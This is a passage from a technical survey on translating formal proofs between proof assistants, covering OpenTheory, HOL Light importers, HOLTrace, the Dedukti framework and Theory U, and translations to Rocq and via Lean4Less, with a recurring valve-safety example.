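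Hurd's original 2009 format shows why the list of assumptions matters. When an article required a theorem, the machine tried to find or derive it. If that failed, the machine asserted the theorem as an axiom and added it to the assumptions. Under these rules, Hurd's own nine-command sample article exports ⊢ true but also assumes ⊢ true, so it proves only that "true" follows from itself.

An article could also define "true" itself instead of assuming its definition, but HOL4 would then have two such constants, which someone would have to align. Duplicates cause more trouble with larger theories. If HOL4 imports HOL Light's complex numbers and everything they depend on, it gets a second copy of the real numbers. Users then can't easily combine the complex numbers with HOL4's probability theory, which uses the first copy. Hurd therefore recommends leaving the real numbers undefined in the article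 and matching them to HOL4's own when importing.

### Packages and names

An OpenTheory package consists of a set of assumptions Γ, a set of theorems Δ, and a proof of Δ from Γ. Hurd, in *Composable Packages for Higher Order Logic Theories* (2010), writes this as Γ ▷ Δ and explains it with a formula. Let t and c be the types and constants that appear in the assumptions, and u and d those that the package defines. The package then establishes:

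∀t, c. Γ(t, c) ⟹ ∃u, d. Δ(t, c, u, d)

For any types and constants that satisfy the assumptions, there are new types and constants for which the theorems hold. The names in Γ are placeholders.

An interpretation file fills in the placeholders by renaming them. In an OpenTheory example, a package about arithmetic modulo some number has a type called "Number.Modular.modular", which the file renames "Data.Word.word". The file also renames addition, multiplication and the other operations, so the general theorems become theorems about machine words.

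This is a restricted form of the interpretations that logicians use. The file can rename a constant, but it can't replace one with a longer formula or limit the quantifiers to certain objects. If the target has no constant with the required properties, somebody has to define one first. But the restriction makes it easier to see what an imported theorem means. For example, when the file maps the article's natural numbers to HOL4's, a theorem that the valve routine halts still means that it halts after an ordinary number of steps.

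Renaming can also make a theory inconsistent. Suppose one package defines the constant "limit" as 100 and another defines it as 50. If a tool combined them without checking, it could prove 100 = 50, and with it any bound on the valve. Hurd's rule for combining two packages is:

(Γ₁ ▷ Δ₁) ∧ (Γ₂ ▷ Δ₂) = (Γ₁ ∪ (Γ₂ − Δ₁)) ▷ (Δ₁ ∪ Δ₂)

The theorems of the first package satisfy assumptions of the second, and any assumptions left unsatisfied become assumptions of the combined package. The rule is valid only if the two packages define different names. A renaming must not give two defined constants the same name, or give a defined constant the name of a constant in the assumptions. OpenTheory's article format also forbids a set of exported theorems that contains two different constants with the same name, because the name would be ambiguous in later articles.

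### The standard library

A package works in every prover only if every prover can satisfy its assumptions. Connecting the libraries of n provers directly would require on the order of n² mappings. Hurd instead published a standard library, so that each prover needs only a mapping between its own library and the standard one.

The first version, which Hurd extracted from HOL Light, exports 450 theorems about basic subjects such as truth values, natural numbers, pairs and lists. It rests on three axioms, all of which HOL4 and ProofPower can prove:

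- Extensionality: any function t equals the function that takes x to t x.
- Choice: if some object has the property P, then the object that the choice operator ε picks for P has it.
- Infinity: there is a function from individuals to individuals that never gives the same value twice but does not reach every individual.

The library has 139 packages, and replaying them separately takes 211,058 primitive inferences. Of these, 1,672 are uses of the axiom command, mostly because a package has to restate each theorem it takes from another package. When Hurd compiled the whole library into a single article, the total fell by 40% to 125,986, and only the three axioms remained.

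Developers can also test whether a new package is portable by linking it to the library. Anything that depends on the peculiarities of one prover then appears as an extra axiom.

The value that a prover gives to division by zero is one such peculiarity, and the library leaves it unspecified. Its only theorem about division and remainders is:

∀m, n. n ≠ 0 ⟹ m = (m div n) × n + m mod n ∧ m mod n < n

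Suppose the engineers prove the valve's bound in a prover that defines m div 0 as 0, and the proof uses this value when the calibration factor is zero. After linking, "m div 0 = 0" remains as an unmet assumption, so the engineers can see that the guarantee depends on a convention.

Hurd could not hide every convention this way. HOL Light and HOL4 both define the number before 0 as 0, and their definition of subtraction uses it, so the library includes that convention too.

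### Unmet assumptions in practice

Ramana Kumar and colleagues had a project in HOL4 to verify an implementation of HOL Light, and they needed a formal description of higher-order logic that John Harrison had written in HOL Light. *Challenges in Using OpenTheory to Transport Harrison's HOL Model from HOL Light* (Kumar, 2013) reports using OpenTheory to move Harrison's definition of the inference rules, with 130 theorems and definitions in all.

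HOL4 could satisfy many of the article's assumptions immediately, but Kumar had to prove 60 more theorems to match the rest exactly, each in less than two lines. Often the two libraries only divided the same facts into theorems differently. For example, the standard library has one theorem stating that every element of an empty list has a property, and another for nonempty lists, while HOL4 combines the two in a single theorem. Proving these assumptions takes some time but does not weaken the guarantee. An assumption that the target cannot prove is more serious, because a user who accepts it as an axiom adds it to the trust base.

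Kumar also had to supply six mappings for constants, most of which HOL4 lacked. One mapping concerned how the provers write numbers. *The Common HOL Platform* (Adams, 2015) explains that HOL Light and HOL4 both build numerals from zero with two operations. One operation doubles a number and adds one. The other just doubles the number in HOL Light, but doubles it and adds two in HOL4. The valve's limit of 100 is therefore a different term in each prover. Michael Norrish, a developer of HOL4, predicted in *article reader for HOL4* (2011) that imitating HOL Light's numerals there would "be a pain".

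Sets were a larger obstacle. Harrison's proof that the inference rules are sound treats a set as a function that returns true for its members, whereas OpenTheory has a separate type for sets. Kumar had not yet moved that proof.

The imported proofs were also practically impossible to edit. Harrison's description did not include rules for defining constants, so Kumar had to add them to the HOL Light source and export everything again. The source file is 30 kilobytes, but the exported article is about 12 megabytes, and each round of exporting, compressing and importing took several minutes.

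Adams's Common HOL project addresses this problem by making the source code itself easier to port. It specifies a basic theory and about 475 programming components that all HOL provers can provide. Code that uses only these components needs little change to move from one prover to another. Adams reports using Common HOL to translate a few thousand lines of code by hand from HOL Light to HOL Zero, a small prover designed to fit the platform.

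Some users still prefer to port proofs by hand. Lawrence Paulson and others manually moved much of HOL Light's multivariate analysis library, which has about 13,000 theorems, to Isabelle/HOL. Paulson argues that automatic translations seldom look natural in the target system. Manual porting also let them generalise many results from n-dimensional spaces to metric or topological spaces, which replaying the original proofs would not do.

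### Isabelle/HOL and type classes

Isabelle/HOL has the same logic with one important addition, type classes. In HOL Light, a type variable stands for any type. In Isabelle/HOL, it can be restricted to the types in a class, such as those with a total order. A theorem about sorting can then apply to every ordered type without stating the order's properties as hypotheses.

Isabelle can replay proofs from HOL Light because HOL Light's type variables correspond to Isabelle type variables without a class restriction. HOL Light cannot always replay Isabelle proofs, because it has no way to write class restrictions and no primitive rule that uses them. OpenTheory's project page accordingly lists HOL Light, HOL4 and ProofPower as able to read and write its packages, but Isabelle as able only to read them.

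HOL Light's logic can still express these theorems if a translator turns the type class into an explicit hypothesis, "if ≤ is a total order on this type". Hurd uses the same method to represent a Haskell type class. His package assumes a type with a total order and proves that the resulting order on lists is also total. Krauss and Schropp, in *A Mechanized Translation from Higher-Order Logic to Set Theory*, built a translator from Isabelle/HOL to Isabelle/ZF that handles type classes. An exporter can therefore move guarantees that use type classes out of Isabelle/HOL, but it has to change the statements and proofs instead of just recording the inferences.

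### Proofs too large to replay

Replaying a proof is simple in principle, but it can take too many steps to be practical. Hurd found that the 6,336 theorems in the core library of a 2009 version of HOL Light took 766,421 primitive inferences to prove, even when each shared part of a proof was counted only once.

Many recorded steps contribute nothing to the final theorems, because automatic proof tools often try something, fail and start again. OpenTheory's compression tool deletes these steps and makes the article build each object only once. Hurd tested it on 18 theories from HOL Light, and their articles shrank by 55% to 85%. The largest went from 207 to 32 megabytes.

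Steven Obua and Sebastian Skalberg had already faced the problem of size when they built the importer described in *Importing HOL into Isabelle/HOL*, which takes proofs from HOL4 and HOL Light. Many parts of a proof in memory can refer to the same lemma, and if a program writes the lemma out at every reference, the file can become exponentially larger than the proof in memory. They therefore saved each shared proof in its own file. HOL4's basic library produced 80,000 files totalling 350 megabytes, which took 50 minutes to save. HOL Light's produced 130,000 files totalling 229 megabytes, which took about 30 minutes. A proof of the Jordan curve theorem, that a closed curve divides the plane into an inside and an outside, produced about a million files, and the ordinary command for listing a directory failed.

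The importer from HOL Light to Isabelle accepted no axioms. If HOL Light specified a constant by an axiom, the user had to map the constant to an existing Isabelle one and prove the corresponding statement in Isabelle. This kept unproved assumptions from entering the trust base unnoticed.

Isabelle's developers later replaced this importer, described in the release notes as "mostly dead", with a faster one by Cezary Kaliszyk and Alexander Krauss. Their *Scalable LCF-style proof translation* (2013) reports that, after some preprocessing, the new tool can import large developments faster than HOL Light itself processes them. It could import Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, in a few hours on ordinary hardware. In 2015, however, Adams judged that all the existing tools would struggle with the whole of Flyspeck.

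Kaliszyk and Krauss used their own file format. When they tried writing the same proofs in OpenTheory's format, the result was roughly ten times larger. In a mailing-list discussion of the importer, Krauss (2013) suggested that one cause might be the complicated way OpenTheory builds substitutions as nested lists on the stack. Kaliszyk and Krauss's format has no stack, and its commands refer to earlier objects by number. Preprocessing marks the last use of each object so the importer can then delete it from memory.

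A team in Nancy updated the importer for the current version of HOL Light. In *HOL Light to Isabelle/HOL Translation, Rebooted*, Bergeron, Glondu and Tourret (2024) found that the changes to the recording code still worked, but some of the mappings between the two libraries did not. HOL Light generates numbered names for types the user has not named, and the numbers had shifted as its library grew, so a mapping that referred to type 18393 now had to refer to type 25411. The importer also failed to reconcile some theorems about lists and sets that HOL Light had used with several types, and the team dropped those mappings. As a result, the processed file for the standard library grew to 106 megabytes, from 30 in 2013.

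The team mainly wanted the compactness theorem for first-order logic, which says that a set of formulas has a model if each of its finite subsets has one. The recording for the surrounding theory took up 642 megabytes, which they cut to 19 by removing everything the theorem did not need. About 800 lines of Isabelle code connect the imported definitions to Isabelle's own. The importer is now easier to run because *Pure/Admin/component_hol_light.scala* (Makarius, 2025) automates the process from downloading HOL Light 3.0.0 to building the file that Isabelle reads.

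### OpenTheory today and HOLTrace

OpenTheory still works as an archive, but its development seems to have slowed or stopped. The project page lists no milestone after 2017 and describes its mailing list as old. Its packages remain useful to other projects. In *ProofCloud*, for example, Wang (2024) translated all of them into the logical framework Dedukti, which checked them in 33 seconds.

Newer tools focus on recording and checking HOL Light proofs efficiently. HOLTrace (2025) stores a proof as a plain text file with one command per line. HOL Light could check and restore a 37.6-megabyte recording of its core library in about a minute on the HOLTrace developers' machine. HOLTrace also includes tools that convert files from OpenTheory and ProofTrace, an earlier recorder by Stanislas Polu.

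HOLTrace's main addition is a stricter check on definitions. By default, it accepts a file only if the running copy of HOL Light already contains every axiom and definition in it, so the restored theorems rely on no new axioms or definitions. HOL Light's kernel keeps lists of axioms and constant definitions but not of type definitions, so HOLTrace has to maintain that list itself and do part of the check outside the kernel. According to a comment in its source code, HOLTrace does not yet rename constants automatically when names collide.

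HOLTrace's *OpenTheory* (2025) describes converting a recent version of OpenTheory's standard library from 13.6 to 7.3 megabytes in under two minutes. The default command then checks the result and rejects it because the library's axioms and definitions differ from HOL Light's, even though Hurd originally extracted the library from HOL Light. A second command accepts the file and adds the new axioms and definitions, which the user then has to check.

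## Moving proofs through a common logical framework

A logical framework is a formal language for defining many logics and checking proofs in each of them. It can act as a hub for provers with different logics, as OpenTheory's standard library does for provers that share a logic. Connecting every pair of n systems directly, with one translator for each direction, would take n(n − 1) translators, or 56 for eight systems. With a framework, each system needs only one translator into it and one out of it, or 2n in total, which is 16 for eight systems.

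This count leaves out some of the work. Thiré (2018), in *Sharing a Library between Proof Assistants*, splits a translation from system A to system B into three steps:

1. Translate the proof from A into the framework's encoding of A.
2. Convert it from the encoding of A to the encoding of B.
3. Translate it from the encoding of B into B.

Steps 1 and 3 always succeed, but step 2 can fail because the proof may use a feature that B lacks. If every pair of encodings needed its own conversion tool, the number of tools would again grow with n². Developers can avoid this by encoding a feature the same way in every logic that has it, so that step 2 requires little conversion.

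Thiré used a framework called Dedukti. According to Blanqui and Gontard, tools can now translate proofs into Dedukti from HOL Light, Rocq, Lean and Agda. Other tools translate from Dedukti to Rocq, Agda, OpenTheory, PVS and Matita, a proof assistant closely related to Rocq.

### The language of Dedukti

Dedukti checks proofs in the λΠ-calculus modulo rewriting. This language extends an older framework, the λΠ-calculus or LF, which has functions and dependent types. Blanqui (2024), in *Translating HOL-Light proofs to Coq*, illustrates dependent types with arrays. If Array(n) is the type of arrays of length n, then a function that joins two arrays has this type:

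Πx : ℕ, Array(x) → Πy : ℕ, Array(y) → Array(x + y)

The type Πx : A, B consists of functions that take an x of type A and return a value of type B, where B may mention x. If B does not mention x, one can write A → B instead.

The framework treats propositions as types, as Rocq and Lean do, so a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

LF lets users declare new symbols, and Dedukti also lets them add rewrite rules. A rule l ↪ r makes Dedukti treat l and r as the same when it compares types. For example, with the rule 1 + 1 ↪ 2, Array(1 + 1) and Array(2) are the same type by conversion. The kernels of Rocq and Lean largely fix the rules of computation, whereas Dedukti users choose rules to suit the logic they are encoding.

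Denis Cousineau and Gilles Dowek showed in 2007 that this language can encode a large family of type theories, and Dedukti grew out of their result. Dedukti's input language has essentially two commands, one for declaring a symbol and one for adding a rule. Several independent programs can check Dedukti files, including Lambdapi, which is also a proof assistant.

### Encoding simple type theory

*Analyzing Individual Proofs as the Basis of Interoperability between Proof Systems* (Dowek, 2017) encodes constructive simple type theory with eight symbols and three rewrite rules. The table gives the symbols in the notation that Blanqui and colleagues later used.

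| Symbol | Type | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Set | TYPE | The collection of simple types |
| ι | Set | The simple type of individuals, such as numbers |
| o | Set | The simple type of propositions |
| ⤳ | Set → Set → Set | Builds the simple type of functions from one type to another |
| El | Set → TYPE | Turns a simple type into the Dedukti type of its elements |
| ⇒ | El o → El o → El o | Implication |
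| ∀ | Πa : Set, (El a → El o) → El o | "For all", over any simple type a |
| Prf | El o → TYPE | Turns a proposition into the Dedukti type of its proofs |

The rules are:

- El (a ⤳ b) ↪ El a → El b
- Prf (p ⇒ q) ↪ Prf p → Prf q
- Prf (∀ a p) ↪ Πz : El a, Prf (p z)

The rule for ⤳ turns the functions of simple type theory into ordinary Dedukti functions. The other two rules give the meaning of the connectives. A proof of p ⇒ q is a function from proofs of p to proofs of q, and a proof of "for all z, p(z)" is a function that takes any z to a proof of p(z).

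The statement ∀p (p ⇒ p), that every proposition implies itself, has a proof short enough to check by hand:

1. In the encoding, the statement is ∀ o (λp : El o, p ⇒ p). A proof must therefore have the type Prf (∀ o (λp : El o, p ⇒ p)).
2. The rule for ∀ rewrites this type to Πp : El o, Prf (p ⇒ p).
3. The rule for ⇒ rewrites it to Πp : El o, Prf p → Prf p.
4. The term λp : El o, λh : Prf p, h takes a proposition p and a proof h of p, and returns h. It has exactly the type in step 3, so Dedukti accepts it as a proof.

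The same method cannot prove ∀p ∀q (p ⇒ q), the claim that every proposition implies every other. A proof would have to return something of type Prf q, but h has type Prf p, and no rule makes these types the same.

Without rewrite rules, the encoding would be clumsier. Assaf and Burel (2015), in *Translating HOL to Dedukti*, explain that in LF, the functions of the encoded logic need special symbols, such as "lam" for building a function and "app" for applying it. The term (λx. x) x becomes app (lam (λx. x)) x, which LF does not treat as equal to x, so a proof would have to include an explicit justification for each such computation.

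### Conditions on the rewrite rules

A bad rewrite rule can do as much damage as a false axiom. Rules should have three properties:

- Confluence: if a term can rewrite to two different terms, those can both rewrite to a common term.
- Type preservation: rewriting a term never changes its type.
- Termination: no term can go on rewriting forever.

Blanqui notes that a program is guaranteed to decide whether a term has a given type only if all three properties hold. According to Assaf and Burel, Dedukti leaves it to the user to ensure confluence and termination.

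Without confluence, the earlier clash between two definitions of "limit" can arise inside a single file. If a user adds the rules limit ↪ 100 and limit ↪ 50, then "100 = 50" follows by reflexivity. Dedukti may accept or reject this proof depending on which rule it tries first, so two checkers could give different results for the same file.

If a rewrite rule does not preserve types, a term that passes the type check can compute to one that fails it. For example, if a rule rewrites a number to a proposition, a sum containing that number becomes meaningless.

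Without termination, the checker may never finish. It may also accept a contradiction, as a variant of Russell's paradox shows. Let ⊥ be the proposition ∀ o (λp : El o, p), which states that every proposition is true. Now declare a proposition "bad" with this rule:

Prf bad ↪ Prf bad → Prf ⊥

1. Let x be a proof of bad. By the rule, x is also a function from proofs of bad to proofs of ⊥. Applying x to itself therefore gives a proof of ⊥.
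2. The function λx : Prf bad, x x thus has the type Prf bad → Prf ⊥. By the rule, this function is itself a proof of bad.
3. Applying the function to itself gives a proof of ⊥.

The term in step 3 rewrites to itself forever, but the new rule is confluent with the others and preserves types. Blanqui and colleagues require only confluence and type preservation of a theory, so a theory in their sense can be inconsistent.

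Termination also helps show that an encoding is faithful to the original logic. If every proof term eventually stops rewriting, it reaches a final form simple enough to read back as a proof in the source logic. Assaf and Burel rely on confluence and termination for their encoding of HOL, and conclude that if Dedukti accepts a proof of a translated statement, that proof corresponds to a valid HOL proof of the original. They call this soundness, but it is the property defined earlier as conservativity.

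These conditions matter most when Dedukti makes the final check. If another prover rechecks the translated proof with its own kernel, users do not have to trust the rewrite rules to accept the proof, just as they do not have to trust an OpenTheory importer.

### Theory U

Theory U, by Blanqui and colleagues, extends the encoding of simple type theory to cover many logics at once. It has 43 symbols and 31 rewrite rules. The first 20 symbols only build ordinary predicate logic, including separate constructive and classical connectives. The rest add features such as functions, subtypes and dependent types.

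Each logic corresponds to a sub-theory made up of some of U's symbols and their rules. The paper identifies 15 sub-theories, including those in the table.

| Sub-theory | Symbols | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal predicate logic | 8 | "Implies" and "for all", over individuals only |
| Constructive predicate logic | 14 | Adds "and", "or", "not", "there is", true and false |
| Constructive simple type theory | 16 | Adds functions, and quantifiers over propositions |
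| Simple type theory with both kinds of connective | 22 | Adds the classical connectives |
| Minimal simple type theory with subtypes | 15 | Has types such as "positive number", as PVS does |
| Calculus of constructions with individuals | 10 | Has dependent types; Rocq, Lean and Matita extend this logic |

Because the logics share symbols, their differences are easy to locate. Dowek finds that the calculus of constructions differs from simple type theory in only three ways: its function types can be dependent, its implication can be dependent, and it has an extra symbol, π, for functions that take proofs and return objects.

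The valve routine illustrates the last two. Suppose division takes a reading x, a calibration factor y and a proof that y is positive, which rules out division by zero. The type of this function needs π, because one of its arguments is a proof. The statement "if y is positive, then x/y ≤ 100" needs dependent implication, because x/y now contains the proof that y is positive. A guarantee that uses this division does not fit directly into simple type theory.

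### Reading off what a proof needs

The main theorem about U allows users to determine which logic a given proof needs. Let S be a sub-theory of U, and let t be a proof of A from the assumptions Γ. If Γ, t and A contain only symbols of S, then

Γ ⊢ᵤ t : A implies Γ ⊢ₛ t : A

In first-order logic, the corresponding fact is obvious, since a ZFC proof that does not use the axiom of choice is a proof in ZF. In U, a proof may depend on rewrite rules that do not appear in it, because Dedukti applies them while comparing types. A sub-theory must therefore satisfy two conditions. The type of each of its symbols must contain only symbols of the sub-theory. If the left side of a rule contains only symbols of the sub-theory, then the sub-theory must include the rule and every symbol on its right side. For instance, U has a rule that rewrites "positive (succ x)" to "true", where succ x is the number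 after x. A sub-theory with "positive" and "succ" must also include "true" and this rule.

The difficult part of the proof is conversion, because a derivation in U might convert one type to another through types that contain symbols outside S. By confluence, the two types rewrite to a common type. Rewriting a type that contains only symbols of S never introduces any others, so the common type also contains only symbols of S. The derivation can then go through that type instead.

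One can therefore find out which axioms a proof needs by listing the symbols it contains. If the valve proof uses none of π, dependent implication, and dependent function types, it may be expressible in HOL4. If it also avoids the classical connectives and the excluded middle, a constructive prover can use it without extra axioms. Blanqui and colleagues cite work by Shuai Wang showing that many proofs from HOL provers are constructive, even though those provers use classical logic.

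The list can include more than a proof needs. A proof from Rocq may use dependent implication throughout even if no conclusion mentions the proof of its hypothesis. In that case, a tool can replace each dependent implication with an ordinary one.

The theorem also applies only to the given proof. A statement in the language of S might have a proof in U that uses other symbols, but no proof in S. This is why Dowek proposes to classify proofs, whereas reverse mathematics classifies theorems by the axioms needed to prove them.

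The theorem also limits how much users have to trust U, whose consistency Blanqui and colleagues conjecture but have not proved. Some closely related theories are inconsistent. For example, U would become inconsistent if it allowed unrestricted quantification over types inside the types of objects, so it allows such quantifiers only at the front of a type. But if a proof stays within a sub-theory known to be consistent, its reliability does not depend on whether all of U is consistent.

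### Translating the OpenTheory library

Assaf and Burel's tool, Holide, translates OpenTheory articles into Dedukti. It executes the commands in an article as any importer would, but it also builds a Dedukti proof term for each theorem. HOL provers define the connectives from equality, so Holide's encoding has symbols for equality and the choice operator, and others for the rules of inference. For example, OpenTheory's eqMp rule becomes a symbol with this type:

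Πp : El o, Πq : El o, Prf (p = q) → Prf p → Prf q

Dedukti accepted the whole standard library. The compressed files grew from 1.7 to 5.9 megabytes. The translation took 40 seconds. Dedukti then took 22 seconds to check the result, while OpenTheory took about 5 seconds to check the original. An earlier direct translation from HOL Light to Rocq, by Chantal Keller and Benjamin Werner, took several hours.

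Conversion could make the translated proofs smaller. To prove f(g((λx. x) a)) = f(g(a)), a HOL prover has to prove that (λx. x) a equals a, then apply g and then f to both sides. In Dedukti, the two sides of the original equation are the same by conversion, so reflexivity proves it in one step.

Holide did not link packages to each other. If a package used a type from another package, the translated file contained no reference to the original definition.

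Dedukti can also combine theorems from different provers without exporting the result. Raphaël Cauderlier and Catherine Dubois used it to verify the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, with definitions from Rocq and lemmas from HOL Light. However, encodings that are consistent separately can contradict each other when combined. For instance, every type in HOL has at least one element, whereas Rocq allows empty types. Assaf and Burel suggest requiring a sample element for every type that a HOL theorem quantifies over. Blanqui and Gontard similarly represent a HOL type as a Rocq type together with one of its elements when they translate to Rocq.

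### Exporting an arithmetic library

Thiré tested the complete route from one prover to several others, starting with a Matita library of about 300 lemmas leading to Fermat's little theorem. The theorem states that if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Matita's logic is much stronger than simple type theory. In Dedukti, Thiré removed the dependent types and the hierarchy of universes (types whose elements are types), and replaced Matita's inductive types with a simple principle of induction on the natural numbers. The resulting proofs needed only constructive simple type theory, with quantifiers over types at the front of statements. Dowek observes that a proof of the theorem in Matita or HOL Light would not by itself show that such a weak logic is enough.

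Thiré then exported the library to OpenTheory, Rocq and back to Matita:

| | Dedukti | OpenTheory | Rocq | Matita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (megabytes) | 1.5 | 41 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Translation time (seconds) | – | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking time (seconds) | 0.1 | 13 | 6 | 2 |

The export to OpenTheory was the hardest, even though its logic is the closest to the one Thiré used. OpenTheory treats two terms as the same only if they differ at most in the names of bound variables, so the translator had to write out a proof of equality whenever Dedukti had unfolded a definition or applied a function during a check. Thiré suspects that these extra steps also explain most of the longer checking time. Rocq and Matita check these equalities by conversion, so the proofs exported to them are small.

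In all three systems, users must still supply about 40 definitions and prove about 80 simple axioms about them. For example, they must choose an exponentiation function and prove that it satisfies n⁰ = 1 and nᵐ⁺¹ = nᵐ × n. Thiré defends this design by arguing that it lets users choose the definitions they want without regenerating the library. Until users prove the axioms, however, the theorems depend on them as unproved assumptions.

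Dowek and Thiré later put the library online in Logipedia, an encyclopedia of formal proofs that offers theorems in the languages of several provers.

### From HOL Light to Rocq

The largest transfer through Dedukti so far is from HOL Light to Rocq. It uses two tools, Hol2dk and Lambdapi, and has five steps:

1. A modified version of HOL Light records each proof step on disk.
2. Hol2dk simplifies the proofs and deletes unused steps.
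3. Hol2dk translates the result into Dedukti or Lambdapi files.
4. Lambdapi translates these files into Rocq files.
5. Somebody proves in Rocq that HOL Light's definitions match Rocq's own.

Other translations can reuse most of these steps. According to Blanqui, developers starting from HOL4 would have to redo only step 1. To translate from HOL Light to Lean, they would redo step 4, and also step 5 unless they had proved the matches in Lambdapi.

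The main difficulty is the size of the proofs. Blanqui's first recording of HOL Light's base library contained 14.3 million steps and took up 5.5 gigabytes. HOL Light's primitive rules deal only with equality, so a simple inference about "and", or even renaming a bound variable, takes many steps. Blanqui changed HOL Light to record such operations as single steps, which reduced the total to 8.5 million. Hol2dk then reduced it to 3.4 million by removing redundant combinations, such as reversing an equation twice, and steps that didn't contribute to any theorem.

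In slides that share the paper's title, Blanqui describes the translation from Lambdapi to Rocq as purely syntactic. Lambdapi deletes El and Prf, which Rocq does not need, and replaces other symbols according to a list the user provides. For instance, HOL Light's type of propositions becomes Rocq's type Prop. The translated proofs also depend on three axioms that are not built into Rocq, about equality of functions, equality of propositions, and choice.

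In 2024, Rocq needed 30 minutes to check the translated base library, and could not check the much larger Multivariate library at all. This library, together with a smaller one on logic, contains more than 20,000 theorems, many of them about real and complex analysis. By 2026, Blanqui and Gontard had made both the base and Multivariate libraries checkable on a machine with 32 processor threads and 128 gigabytes of memory:

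| | Base library | Multivariate library |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's running time | 1 min 10 s to check | 2 h 30 min to check and record |
| Size of the Rocq files | 1 GB | 91 GB |
| Rocq's checking time | 10 min | 21 h |
| Rocq's checking time with Mathcomp | 50 min | Several days |

They achieved this without further changes to the logic. They split large proofs across several files, shared type abbreviations among all the files, and made each file depend on the statements of earlier theorems instead of their proofs. Rocq can then check a file without waiting for the proofs of the theorems it uses, so it can check more files in parallel. The guarantee is complete only when every file has passed.

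The last row of the table shows how much connecting the theorems to Mathcomp, a widely used Rocq library, slows checking. Each generated file must import Mathcomp, which takes more than 7 seconds, whereas Rocq previously checked most files in less than one. Blanqui and Gontard are experimenting with a way to check the proofs first and connect them to Mathcomp afterwards. Each proof would take as parameters the Rocq functions that replace HOL Light's, along with proofs that they match.

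Because the proofs are so large, Blanqui and Gontard's package, rocq-hollight, contains only definitions and statements. A separate script regenerates and checks the proofs. Users who do not run it have to trust that Rocq checked the proofs on the developers' machine and that the package contains the same statements.

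## Moving proofs into a logic that lacks something they use

HOL Light's proofs fit into Rocq because Rocq's logic, with three extra axioms, can express everything they use. A proof going the other way, or from Lean to Dedukti, often relies on something the target does not have. A translator then has three choices:

- Eliminate the feature by rewriting the proof without it, as Thiré did with the dependent types in Matita's arithmetic library.
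- Encode the feature using what the target does have. For example, HOL Light cannot define the space ℝⁿ for a variable number n, so its library replaces n with a type that has n elements.
- Add the feature to the target as an axiom.

Elimination fails if the proof needs the feature. Encoding works more often, but it has its own drawbacks. *Lean-auto* (2025), which presents a tool that sends Lean goals to automated provers, explains that a full encoding of Lean's logic would be very large, so translators leave some features out. The automated prover may then prove a translated statement whose original is unprovable. Lean-auto avoids this by replacing general definitions with the specific instances needed for a goal. Adding an axiom is the easiest option, but it enlarges the trust base and can contradict the target's existing axioms.

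### Equalities that Lean checks by conversion

Consider again the division function that takes a reading, a calibration factor and a proof that the factor is positive. Suppose one lemma about the valve divides using a proof v₁, and another divides using a different proof v₂. Lean treats the two quotients as the same term, because its conversion includes a rule called proof irrelevance:

if A is a proposition and v₁ and v₂ are proofs of A, then v₁ ≡ v₂

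A related rule, K-like reduction, concerns casts, which take an element of type A and a proof that A = B and return an element of B. In most type theories, a cast from A to A disappears by computation only if the proof is an explicit use of reflexivity, but Lean removes the cast whatever the proof looks like. Lean also identifies any two elements of a type that can have only one element.

Dedukti cannot express these rules directly. A rewrite rule applies to terms that begin with a particular symbol, whatever their types, but proof irrelevance applies to terms of any shape whose type is a proposition. Blanqui and Vaishnav find a similar problem with the rule that identifies a function t with λx. t x, but most Dedukti checkers have that rule built in.

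### Replacing conversion with casts

Rishikesh Vaishnav's tool Lean4Less translates Lean proofs into Lean⁻, a smaller theory without the problematic rules. The translation keeps proof irrelevance as an axiom, so proofs can cite v₁ = v₂ as a theorem instead of relying on the kernel to check it silently. K-like reduction then becomes provable. Wherever a Lean proof relied on one of these rules, the tool inserts a cast.

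A small example from Blanqui and Vaishnav shows how this works. In terms of the valve, let A be the proposition "the calibration factor is positive", with proofs v₁ and v₂. Let B(v) be the statement that the quotient computed with the proof v is at most 100. Somebody has a proof x of B(v₁) and needs a proof of B(v₂). In Lean, x already is one, because B(v₁) and B(v₂) are the same by conversion. In Lean⁻, the translator has to build a proof:

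1. Proof irrelevance, now an ordinary theorem π, gives v₁ = v₂.
2. Applying B to both sides gives B(v₁) = B(v₂). Call the lemma for this step cArg.
3. A cast along this equation turns x into a proof of B(v₂).

Leaving out the arguments that a reader can infer, the complete term is:

cast (cArg B (π v₁ v₂)) x

The theorem π needs no new axiom if the target has propositional extensionality, which makes equivalent propositions equal and is already an axiom in Lean's library. If a proposition A has a proof, it is equivalent to the proposition True, and so equal to it. True has only one proof up to equality, so A does too.

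Vaishnav requires the translated term to differ from the original only by added casts. This rules out degenerate translations, and deleting the casts recovers the original proof. Vaishnav checks the output with a version of Lean's checker that has the two rules switched off, then uses the ordinary Lean kernel to confirm that each translated statement still equals the original.

The tool builds on Lean4Lean, a second checker for Lean, written in Lean. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that the checker can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Vaishnav modified it so that whenever it uses proof irrelevance, it also produces a proof of the equality.

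| | Standard library | A Mathlib module on rational numbers, with its dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and theorems | 29,859 | 113,899 |
| Share using the removed rules | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Size before and after | 226 MB, 261 MB | 1,485 MB, 1,501 MB |
| Time to translate | 18 min | 32 min |
| Checking time before and after | 2 min 19 s, 3 min 9 s | 5 min 11 s, 5 min 44 s |

Lean4Less has also translated Mathlib's basic theory of the real numbers. It still runs out of memory on larger parts of Mathlib, and a single definition can take more than ten minutes. Vaishnav (2026) explains one cause in *Translating Proofs from Lean to Dedukti*. If the checker has to unfold an earlier definition, the new proof can pick up large terms from that definition that the original checker never examined, and these terms accumulate from one theorem to the next.

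Casts can also end up in statements. If a statement is well-formed only because of K-like reduction, its translation contains a cast that the proof has to remove. Vaishnav calls this "transport hell" and considers it unavoidable.

Another gap comes from how Lean's kernel computes the greatest common divisor. It uses fast built-in arithmetic, which is safe only if the function's defining equations hold by conversion. One of them fails in Lean⁻ because Lean's definition of the function depends on K-like reduction, so Vaishnav disabled the shortcut. The tool now gives up on any theorem that computes the greatest common divisor of large numbers, and on anything that depends on one.

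### Universe levels

Lean sorts its types into universes to avoid paradoxes such as a type of all types. The lowest, U₀, is Prop, the universe of propositions. Each universe Uᵢ is an element of the next, Uᵢ₊₁. If A is in Uᵢ and B is in Uⱼ, then the type of functions from A to B is in the universe with level imax(i, j):

- imax(i, 0) = 0
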